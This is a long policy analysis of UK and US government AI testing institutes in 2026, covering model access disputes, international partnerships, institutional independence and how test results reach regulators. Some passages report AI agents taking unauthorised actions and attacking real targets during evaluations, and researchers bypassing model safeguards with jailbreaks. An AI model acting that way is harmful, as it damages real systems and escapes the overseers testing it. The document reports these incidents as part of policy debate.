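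That advice could become outdated if progress slows. The Jakarta Post quoted AISI in December as seeing "no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow down. This is weaker than predicting that it will continue, because there might be no evidence of a slowdown before it happens.

### Can companies predict what governments will want?

For a developer, predictability also means knowing which tests to expect, how long they will take and what will happen afterwards. Shared standards can help. If several governments accept results produced in the same way, a company can prepare a model for testing once instead of once for each country. It can also run a similar test months before release, when a problem is easier to fix. AISI's free Inspect software and NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift both help with this.

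The subjects of government testing have been fairly stable. The American centre tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under Biden and continued to do so under Trump. A company that built teams and safeguards in these areas in 2024 would have found them just as useful in 2026.

Government policy around the tests changed repeatedly, however. Between January 2025 and September 2026 the Trump administration revoked Biden's reporting requirements, renamed the centre twice, renegotiated its first two agreements, added a separate process for hacking tests with unpublished rules, and asked two companies to withhold new models from AISI. Clayton's task force is due to recommend another federal approach early in 2027.

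A company could reasonably have welcomed several of these changes, and none of them imposed a heavy burden by itself. But developers plan large models a year or more ahead. A developer that began work in autumn 2025 on a model for release in autumn 2026 could not have known that the second testing process would exist or which officials would run it. Smaller developers have to guess at such changes because they cannot keep staff in Washington to follow them, as large companies can.

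Britain has been steadier, because AISI has kept the same chair and much the same technical agenda through two changes of prime minister. Companies there now face a different uncertainty, because ministers have not yet decided how to respond to a law MPs have proposed.

Some of the unpredictability is unavoidable, because an institute cannot keep the same test every year or publish all its questions in advance. But it could commit to how much notice it will give, how long it will keep a model, which version it needs and who will see the results. These commitments would not weaken a test, and the announced agreements include hardly any of them.

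Changes in the technology also cause changes in policy. The White House ordered its hacking tests in June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview surprised evaluators, and the timing is probably not a coincidence. Officials will keep improvising rules as long as new models keep surprising governments, so companies that want stable rules have their own reason to help the institutes forecast better.

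## How do institutes in different countries work together, and what happens when access is withheld?

The institutes work together through an international network and bilateral agreements between governments. Scientists use both to share methods and findings, but neither gives a government the right to see another country's unreleased models. Britain's early access to American models depends on the consent of the companies and, as events in 2026 showed, of the US government.

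### From two institutes to a network

In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, the US and UK governments signed a memorandum of understanding on testing AI. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reports that the two institutes would develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model and look into exchanging staff. AISI adds that they would share access to models. That autumn, the institutes went beyond the agreed minimum by jointly testing two models before release.

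Both governments also promised to seek similar agreements elsewhere. The UK had made one in February 2024 with Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, and made another with Canada in May. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union as members. The members wanted to agree on how to test models, so that a result from one country would mean the same thing in another.

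The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists China and India among the countries with similar institutes, but neither was a founding member. China's absence matters more because Chinese companies build many of the strongest open-weight models.

By May 2026 the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The new name also omits "safety", but it is a fair description of what the members do together.

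### A test in ten languages

The members' first joint exercise was a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore's institute then led a larger one, published in 2025, on how well safeguards work in different languages. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with jailbreak attempts. Both a language model and people graded the answers.

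Because both models were open-weight, the results say little about the safeguards on closed products.

The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the kind of harm. The automated grades also did not always match the human ones, which makes it harder to compare languages. If a model refused 90% of harmful requests in each of two languages, but the automated grader misclassified 2% of the refusals as help in one language and 10% in the other, the reported refusal rates would be about 88% and 81% (author's illustration).

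A bad translation can have a similar effect by turning a dangerous question into a harmless one. The participants recommended translations that suit the local culture, more thorough checks of the automated grader's instructions, and clearer guidelines for human graders. Institutes that want to compare results therefore need to agree on how to translate and grade the tests, as well as which model to test.

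### Britain's agreements with Australia, Germany and Canada

In April 2026, AISI's results on Claude Mythos Preview attracted attention abroad. Later that month Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she added that nobody should see this as weakening the relationship with the United States.

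Australia came first, with a memorandum that ministers were due to sign in Canberra on 25 May. Under it, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute share what they learn about frontier models, including how people could use them in cyberattacks and in defence. They also research emerging risks and develop best practice for evaluations, and they may exchange staff. Australia probably gains more at first, because AISI has been testing models since early 2024. British methods may also influence how Australia enforces its rules, because the Australian institute is to advise the regulator that the government announced in November.

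Germany and Britain issued a joint statement on 30 June. AISI describes it as an agreement to collaborate on the safe development of advanced AI and on understanding and managing its risks.

The October agreement with Canada, which renewed the partnership of 2024, is more detailed. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports three areas of work:

- **Standards.** The two countries will develop compatible security standards, so that each can recognise practices that meet the other's.
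- **Information.** They will share more of it, using the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand, for sensitive reports.
- **Technical work.** They will regularly compare notes on new capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The intelligence channels could be the most useful part, because an institute that finds a working method of attack can't safely publish it or send it by ordinary email. The promises on staff exchanges are weaker, since Britain and Canada will only "explore" them and the Australian memorandum only makes them possible.

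None of these partners makes the leading closed models, so the agreements can't replace access to American ones. They mainly help spread what AISI learns. According to The Star, AISI was the only foreign government body that had received Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. If AISI lost access, other governments would also lose an early source of information.

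### The export order of June 2026

In June, American allies had a warning that the US could cut off their access to AI models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reported that on June 12th Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

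The order came after security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the treasury secretary. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). On 16 June, four days into the ban, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The statement was meant to show that Britain was actively involved, but AISI's early access had not stopped British users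 from losing access to the models after release.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. AISI evidently had Mythos 5 again by late July, because the model was part of the tests that went wrong that month. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* cited the June order as an example of how quickly access can change. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* cited an August Financial Times report that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models.

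### How AISI lost early access and got it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos model. It did not give the model to AISI. The Financial Times revealed this about a week later and reported that comparable American organisations had received the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called it the first time a major model had been kept from AISI before launch.

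ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* made the narrower claim that AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that when an MP asked in January which companies had given AISI early access, the government replied that it gives no "running commentary" on the models being tested.

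On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons. Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied in general terms about AI and national security, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

The next day, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. It did not get Mythos 5.1 either, so Anthropic does not seem to have singled out Britain.

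Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September, on a visit where he promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. ITPro linked it to three models the companies launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

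The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan said in a speech the following day that Britain had been working with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought together ministers and technology executives, according to NDTV Profit.

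Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, and it does not measure how long AISI was without a model it wanted. When Narayan spoke, 41 days had passed since the release of Mythos 5.1, and the only model he is reported to have named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, which is better evidence that OpenAI's models were available again.

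### What is confirmed, and what each side says

Much of this account comes from people who would not give their names. The table separates their claims from public statements.

| Claim | Public statements | Press reports and unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before launch | A letter from AISI's director to MPs; Anthropic's statement that only US organisations had the model | British officials speaking to the Financial Times |
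| The White House asked two companies to hold back new models | None from the White House or the companies when the story broke | Two sources speaking to Politico, one of them a senior US official; a British official speaking to Bloomberg |
| The White House's request was the reason AISI missed Mythos 5.1 | None | A suspicion among some British officials |
| The White House reversed its policy | Narayan's remarks about talks with the US to retain access | The Telegraph |
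| AISI was testing new models by 12 October | Narayan, who named Gemini 4 Argon | None needed |

The request itself is fairly well supported, because unnamed officials in both governments confirmed it. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's two sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing models with partners, and that the policy applied to "every new frontier model that comes out" because the companies are American.

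Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard, instead described the request as a change in policy. Only weeks earlier, AISI had received GPT-6 Astra before its release, which supports Bloomberg's description. But both descriptions could be accurate if American officials had finished reviewing Astra before AISI received it.

It is much less certain that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states this as fact, but the British source quoted by the Financial Times said only that some officials suspected American pressure. Anthropic declined to comment, although its launch announcement said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more partners access. This wording fits the officials' suspicion, but Anthropic had been hit by an export ban in June and might have been cautious without being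 asked.

The British government played down the dispute throughout. The Indian Express, carrying a Reuters report, noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. Even Narayan's word "retain" implies that Britain had not lost anything. Ministers had good reason to be discreet during negotiations, but their discretion makes it hard to tell how much testing AISI missed.

### Testing models made abroad

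AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, argued in his letter that the missing model mattered less than it seemed. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying that AISI's relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". If the leading companies' models improve at about the same pace, AISI can learn roughly what the newest models can do by testing whichever ones it receives.

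This argument is reasonable for capability but weaker for behaviour and safeguards, which depend on how each company trains and protects its models. In AISI's July tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took almost all of the unauthorised actions. An institute that had tested only OpenAI's models would have had a much more reassuring picture, so missing the Mythos series was a particularly serious gap.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects the problem to get worse. He wrote that the report about Mythos 5.1 was "just the start of what is to come" and that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". According to The Next Web, he believes Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network that depends on early access to American models may look like an attempt to govern American technology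 from abroad.

The outcome in October is some evidence against his argument, because the White House gave way within three weeks. However, ministers obtained the reversal by lobbying, and an administration that grants access as a favour can also withdraw it. Access could even become a bargaining chip in disputes unrelated to AI testing. Preston Byrne, a lawyer who looked at the matter from the American side, suggested that Britain might get models earlier if it regulated online speech less.

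Britain could try to become less dependent on American goodwill by building more AI itself. The minister who reassured the Lords in June said the government was investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, including £500 million directly for British AI firms. That is a lot for a government programme, but The Next Web's critics of AISI's position were talking about models from companies that spend far more. A British rival seems unlikely within the two years McBride mentions.

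Another approach is to make AISI valuable even without early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it research neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower controls it.

Burnham has chosen a similar role for the institute. On 30 November he offered its expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Trump had already dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", so these plans could put new strain on the relationship that AISI's access depends on.

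### Should American officials test first?

The best argument for the White House's request is that it gives American agencies and companies time to repair software flaws before hostile states have a similar model. Homeland Security News Wire describes this as the administration's strategy after Mythos first appeared. It also mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. Each additional user makes such access slightly more likely, and American officials do not directly control a foreign institute.

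The official's reported explanation did not include AISI's accident in July, though it would have been an obvious point to add. American companies had similar accidents in 2026, so it would not have been a strong reason to distrust British testers in particular.

The security argument also has a weakness, because keeping the model from AISI leaves fewer skilled people looking for software flaws. British and American organisations use much of the same software, so a flaw that AISI finds in London may well exist in an American hospital. Homeland Security News Wire itself favours giving these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too.

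A second tester is also likely to notice flaws the first one misses. If one team has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw and another has a 50% chance, and they work independently, at least one of them will find it 80% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, author's arithmetic). The gain is smaller if both teams use the same methods, because they tend to miss the same flaws. This is a concern because AISI's Inspect software is also popular with evaluators in the United States.

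Both institutes found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which supports having a second tester. Because they were looking for different things, the example is better evidence for dividing the work than for repeating the same test.

Capacity and openness strengthen the case. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The American centre was still not publishing its research in November, the Associated Press reported. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials behind the pause in publication. His office later made the request about AISI. If both restrictions had stayed in place, the public would have had little government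 evidence about new American models.

For the longer term, Rasser proposes a new American agency, set up by law, that would review the security of frontier models and work towards mutual recognition with allies, so that each country would accept the others' results. This would spare developers from repeating the same test, but it could also remove an independent second check. The allies could avoid that by recognising each other's routine tests and dividing the harder questions between them.

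Much of the disagreement is about timing. If American officials finish testing before the launch, AISI can test a version in which the developer has already fixed the flaws they found. This is arguably more useful than both testing the same version at the same time. AISI got no time with Mythos 5.1 before its launch, though it needed only four days for its hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. An agreement that reserved even one week for AISI before each launch would still let American agencies start protecting their systems first.

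## How independent are the institutes of companies and politicians?

AISI and CAISI are both part of governments and need companies to share their models, so neither is fully independent. We can judge how independent they are more easily by asking who grants access to models, who funds them, who decides what they publish, who appoints their heads, and where their staff come from and go. The table summarises the answers as of early December 2026.

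| Question | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | Developers and, in practice, the US government | Developers | The full terms of the agreements |
| Who pays? | British taxpayers, with company money in one grant fund | American taxpayers | Little doubt here |
| Who decides what to publish? | AISI and the government; the division of power is unclear | White House officials have intervened since June 2026 | Findings that somebody softened or dropped |
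| Who appoints the head? | The government | The Commerce Department, with White House intervention | Why Collin Burns lost the post in April |
| Where do staff come from? | Developers, universities, the security services | Developers, universities, other agencies | Where people go when they leave |

Both institutes are fairly safe from financial pressure by companies. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, more than three times its annual budget. The American centre's funding is less secure, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls it "precarious". OpenAI has campaigned for the centre to get more money, which gives the company some influence even though it does not fund the centre itself.

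### Why a tester might go easy on a company

An institute needs the developer's cooperation for each new model. If each harsh report carried a 10% chance that the company would refuse next time, the chance of at least one refusal after five such reports would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵, author's illustration). Even if nobody at the company made a threat, the testers might delay a report, soften its wording or study a less awkward question.

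Companies want frank criticism in private because it helps them fix their products. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. They list none from CAISI, although this may reflect secrecy as much as weaker testing. The pressure to be gentle therefore applies mainly to what an institute tells the public.

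AISI also has to stay on good terms with the US government, since it worked with both the government and the developers before its October 2026 tests of the latest models, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

The American centre has a different problem, because its official duties since 2025 include serving as industry's main contact in the government and resisting foreign regulation of American technology. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argued that these duties departed from the earlier institute's mission of working with academics and civil society as well as companies. They may also make the centre hesitate to publish a finding that a foreign regulator could use against an American company.

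### What AISI has published about its partners

AISI has published results that were probably unwelcome to its partners. Its August 2026 report on the accident in its own tests named the Anthropic and OpenAI models responsible. The findings also had political consequences, as GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* soon used the report to argue that Britain's light regulation of AI looked untenable.

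AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in the month OpenAI released the model, although OpenAI was helping to fund the Alignment Project. In November OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. This is the best evidence that AISI can criticise a company without losing access.

The evidence from Anthropic is less clear. It withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI at the start of September, only weeks after the report on Mythos 5. This could look like punishment for the report, but nobody has produced evidence for that, and American pressure would explain it equally well.

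AISI has been more protective of its partners when they refuse access. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* explains that the committee also wanted AISI to disclose which models it had tested, a summary of the results and any changes it had requested. The government was still declining in January 2026 to name the companies that gave early access, and the public learnt about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper.

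This reticence matters because a voluntary system depends partly on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of a public refusal. If the institute keeps a refusal secret, the company faces no consequences for it.

Outsiders can see AISI's harsh reports but not how many others it softened or never wrote. When AISI publishes nothing about a model, they cannot tell whether the result was harmless, a confidentiality clause prevented publication, or AISI wanted to please a company. A public list of every completed test, with a short reason for withholding any result, would make these reasons easier to tell apart. It would also give MPs much of what they asked for in 2024.

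### Staff who move between government and developers

Both institutes have recruited senior people from the companies they test. Researchers who hope to return to industry may avoid offending a future employer, and even honest people who trained at the same few companies may share the same blind spots. Paul Christiano has a more direct conflict of interest than a past job would create, because he advises the American centre while sitting on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. This is acceptable only if he stays out of the centre's work on OpenAI's models.

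The usual reply is that governments cannot get the expertise anywhere else. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the government struggles to recruit testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British institute has the same difficulty. MPs think the institute's work depends on access to talent, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

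Kratsios is right about recruitment, but short tours could make the conflict of interest worse. Someone on a two-year posting will soon need another job, and the obvious employers are the companies whose models they have been testing. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* instead recommends a permanent agency with well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts. This would cost more, but it would give good researchers a reason to stay.

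Former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff held senior posts at AISI while it published its most critical findings, which suggests that hiring from developers does not by itself make an institute reluctant to criticize them. Much less is known about the people who leave. Figures on how many join a developer, and how soon, would be more informative than the biographies of senior staff.

### Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic

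The best-documented move from the British government to an AI developer is Rishi Sunak's. Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, sought official advice in 2025 on becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised former ministers on whether a new job might damage the integrity of government, replied in *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

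It did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward for what Sunak had done in office. He had no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic as prime minister, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a round table with him and other business leaders in May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. The government's cooperation agreement with Anthropic, which includes research with AISI, dates from February 2025, seven months after he left office. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife founded.

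The committee was more concerned about what he might do next. A former prime minister knows a great deal of confidential information and can reach almost anyone in government, and Britain was still debating how to regulate AI. The committee therefore advised that, for two years from his last day in office, he should not lobby or contact the government on Anthropic's behalf, or advise on bids for government work. He had to limit his role to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Anthropic agreed in writing to keep him away from lobbying.

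These limits ran for two years from July 2024, when Sunak left office, rather than from when he started the job. They expired in July 2026, about ten months after the committee's letter and before the dispute over Mythos 5.1 began in September. There is no sign that Sunak had any part in that dispute. He is still barred from using privileged information from his time in office and, as an MP, from paid lobbying. Even so, starting the two years when a former minister takes the job would protect the government better.

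The appointment rules cover former civil servants too. They are mainly meant to stop people exploiting contacts and secrets after leaving. They would do little about a tester who wrote a gentler report while still at AISI in the hope of a job.

### CAISSI and the White House

Politicians have restricted the American centre, CAISI, much more visibly than companies have. White House officials halted its public reports in June 2026 and told it to remove its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. A White House memo on national security from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

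In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. They were to report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) followed on 8 November. Two former government officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office while the centre remained part of Commerce. The centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The sources stayed anonymous to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The account is plausible because it fits the October plan, but nobody has publicly described how the arrangement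 works. An informal reporting line is harder to scrutinise than a formal one because there may be no record of who gave an instruction.

The centre has continued to issue guidance and took part in a published assessment of a Chinese model, so the public now mainly lacks its results on American models. The evidence points more towards security concerns and a struggle for control within the administration than towards officials shielding American companies. OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve the centre's power, and some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence over testing.

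### Would moving closer to the president help?

The Associated Press reported that critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. A scientist who reports to a political office may learn which findings the office wants, even if nobody edits the report. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what government testing is for if the biggest companies are encouraged to run or hire their own evaluators.

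Others think that officials who work closer to Trump could win the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Independence is of limited value if nobody consults the centre, and the events of June support their view. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to it, but that the results had little effect on the decision. The president's advisers and several business leaders fought over the decision instead.

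An institute can have influence and remain independent if its scientists can publish. AISI is in the Cabinet Office, at least as close to the head of government as the American centre is, and it continues to publish critical results. But British law doesn't guarantee its freedom to publish either. The Tony Blair Institute described an earlier plan, reported in the press, to make AISI an arm's-length body, which would have given it some distance from ministers. The AI bill that was meant to do this never reached Parliament.

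Burnham asked AISI to publish its November letter. The letter suited him because he was seeking an international agreement on the risks it described. A finding that embarrassed the prime minister would be a better test of AISI's independence.

American legislators have proposed the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish the centre in law and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. According to Transformer, some members have considered moving it to another department, because Commerce's main mission is economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Establishing the centre in law would not restore publication unless the law also required the centre to publish.

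### Congress and the American centre

Members of both parties have objected to the halt in publication, for different reasons. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, saw publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in August that information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models was missing (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). Neither mainly accused the centre of protecting American companies.

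That month, five Democratic senators also asked the administration to explain how it decides to restrict access to advanced models. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in October that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, and she set a deadline of 6 November (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covered the whole department, so it does not show how the testing centre responds to Congress. On 12 November she told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records (House Committee on Science,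 Space and Technology, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026).

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, so from January 2027 they will be able to issue subpoenas rather than just write letters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises of investigations into AI companies and their links with the White House. Congress could then demand the centre's unpublished assessments, although the administration would probably resist on grounds of national security.

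### Parliament and AISI

British MPs have had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI as part of its inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to complain that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had replied only that week, offering a date in the parliamentary recess for the party conferences, when members would be unavailable. Byrne wrote that Parliament did not expect public institutions to behave this way and asked for a response by 15 September.

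It is unclear whether AISI met that deadline or when the meeting took place. De Zoete wrote to MPs in September about the missing Mythos 5.1, so the institute was answering some questions from Parliament. AISI's change of department and the accident in its tests had come within days of each other that summer. Those events would help explain a slow reply, but they also gave MPs good reason to want a meeting.

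The episode is weak evidence that AISI avoids scrutiny, since poor scheduling would produce the same result. But it shows that Parliament has little to rely on if the institute is slow, because no founding law sets out what AISI must report to MPs or how often. If AISI had to appear before a committee each year and provide the list of tests that MPs requested in 2024, Parliament could ask about pressure from both companies and ministers.

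## How do test results reach regulators, and should testing be compulsory?

As of early December 2026, neither British law nor US federal law required anyone to act on a test result. AISI or CAISI can take a finding to the developer, ministers, the security agencies or the people who write technical standards, and each decides how to respond. Only a legislature can make a response compulsory.

### From a finding to action

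The developer usually learns of test results first and can act on them fastest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. In September 2025, UK AISI and the NCSC explored how far the software industry's approach to reporting bugs could work for AI safeguards. Under that approach, someone who finds a bug normally tells the maker privately and withholds the details until a fix is ready. This suits a faulty filter, but if a model is very good at hacking, many people besides the developer have to prepare for it.

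Advice can also reach ministers quickly. A letter from AISI's directors on self-improving AI was dated Sunday 29 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted it to a committee of MPs the next day, and his office published it that afternoon. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The letter gave him evidence for a speech, but it did not lead to new duties for any company.

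The NCSC turns findings into advice for everyone who runs a computer network. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them. According to Help Net Security, he expected open-weight models to match the two Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027. He told organisations to disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Until they do, he said, they should assume that attackers may already be inside those systems.

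The government had reacted in much the same way in April, when AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than any earlier model. It sent business leaders an open letter, which techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* summarises. The government urged boards to take security seriously, and firms to use Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protection, and sign up for the NCSC's free alerts. Both times the test changed the urgency of the advice much more than its content. That is reasonable, because a well-kept network is harder to break into whether the attacker is a person or a model.

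Most organisations can ignore such advice, and the government struggles to follow it. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that the government's central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses in public systems from 50 days to eight, but Haigh recommends fixing them within hours. Regulators with legal powers over an industry could insist on more. The Straits Times reported that the Bank of England, which supervises banks, flagged risks from frontier AI in late November. The Bank can put pressure on banks in ways that AISI cannot.

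Findings also inform technical standards, such as the practices for containing AI agents that CAISI and two other American agencies published in October. Such standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

### Has a finding ever stopped a release?

Nobody has published a case in which an institute's finding delayed, restricted or stopped the release of a frontier model. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic restructured some of its safeguards in response to the institutes' findings, but neither company has reported moving a launch date because of them.

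The biggest interventions of 2026 had causes other than government testing. The US export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June followed a discovery by researchers at Amazon. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would delay the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV does not link the decision to any government test.

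Accidents during testing seem to have influenced rule-making more than test scores have. After AI agents attacked real targets during tests in the summer, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for real-time oversight. "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough," he said in the *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations*. In October Narayan promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to deal with loss of control. That promise, which stemmed from the accidents, is the clearest public link between testing AI models and a proposed British law.

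### Who can demand a test?

The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsory testing. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can ask for access to a model through the developer's API or by other technical means, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

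A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, so the Commission has a much weaker claim to a model that nobody in Europe can use. Its power is therefore not a general right to test every model before release. The Commission has had this power for only four months, too short a time to judge how often it will use it.

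Some American states use private auditors instead, and Illinois adopted a law to do so in July 2026. This lets a state without a technical institute have models checked, and audit firms can pay higher salaries than a government can. But auditors usually depend on the companies they audit for income, and they normally lack the classified knowledge that makes government testers useful for assessing weapons risks.

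| Place | Who tests | Who can compel access | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI | Nobody | No legal penalty |
| US, federal | CAISSI and security agencies | Nobody | No legal penalty |
| EU | The Commission or its appointed experts | The Commission | A possible fine |
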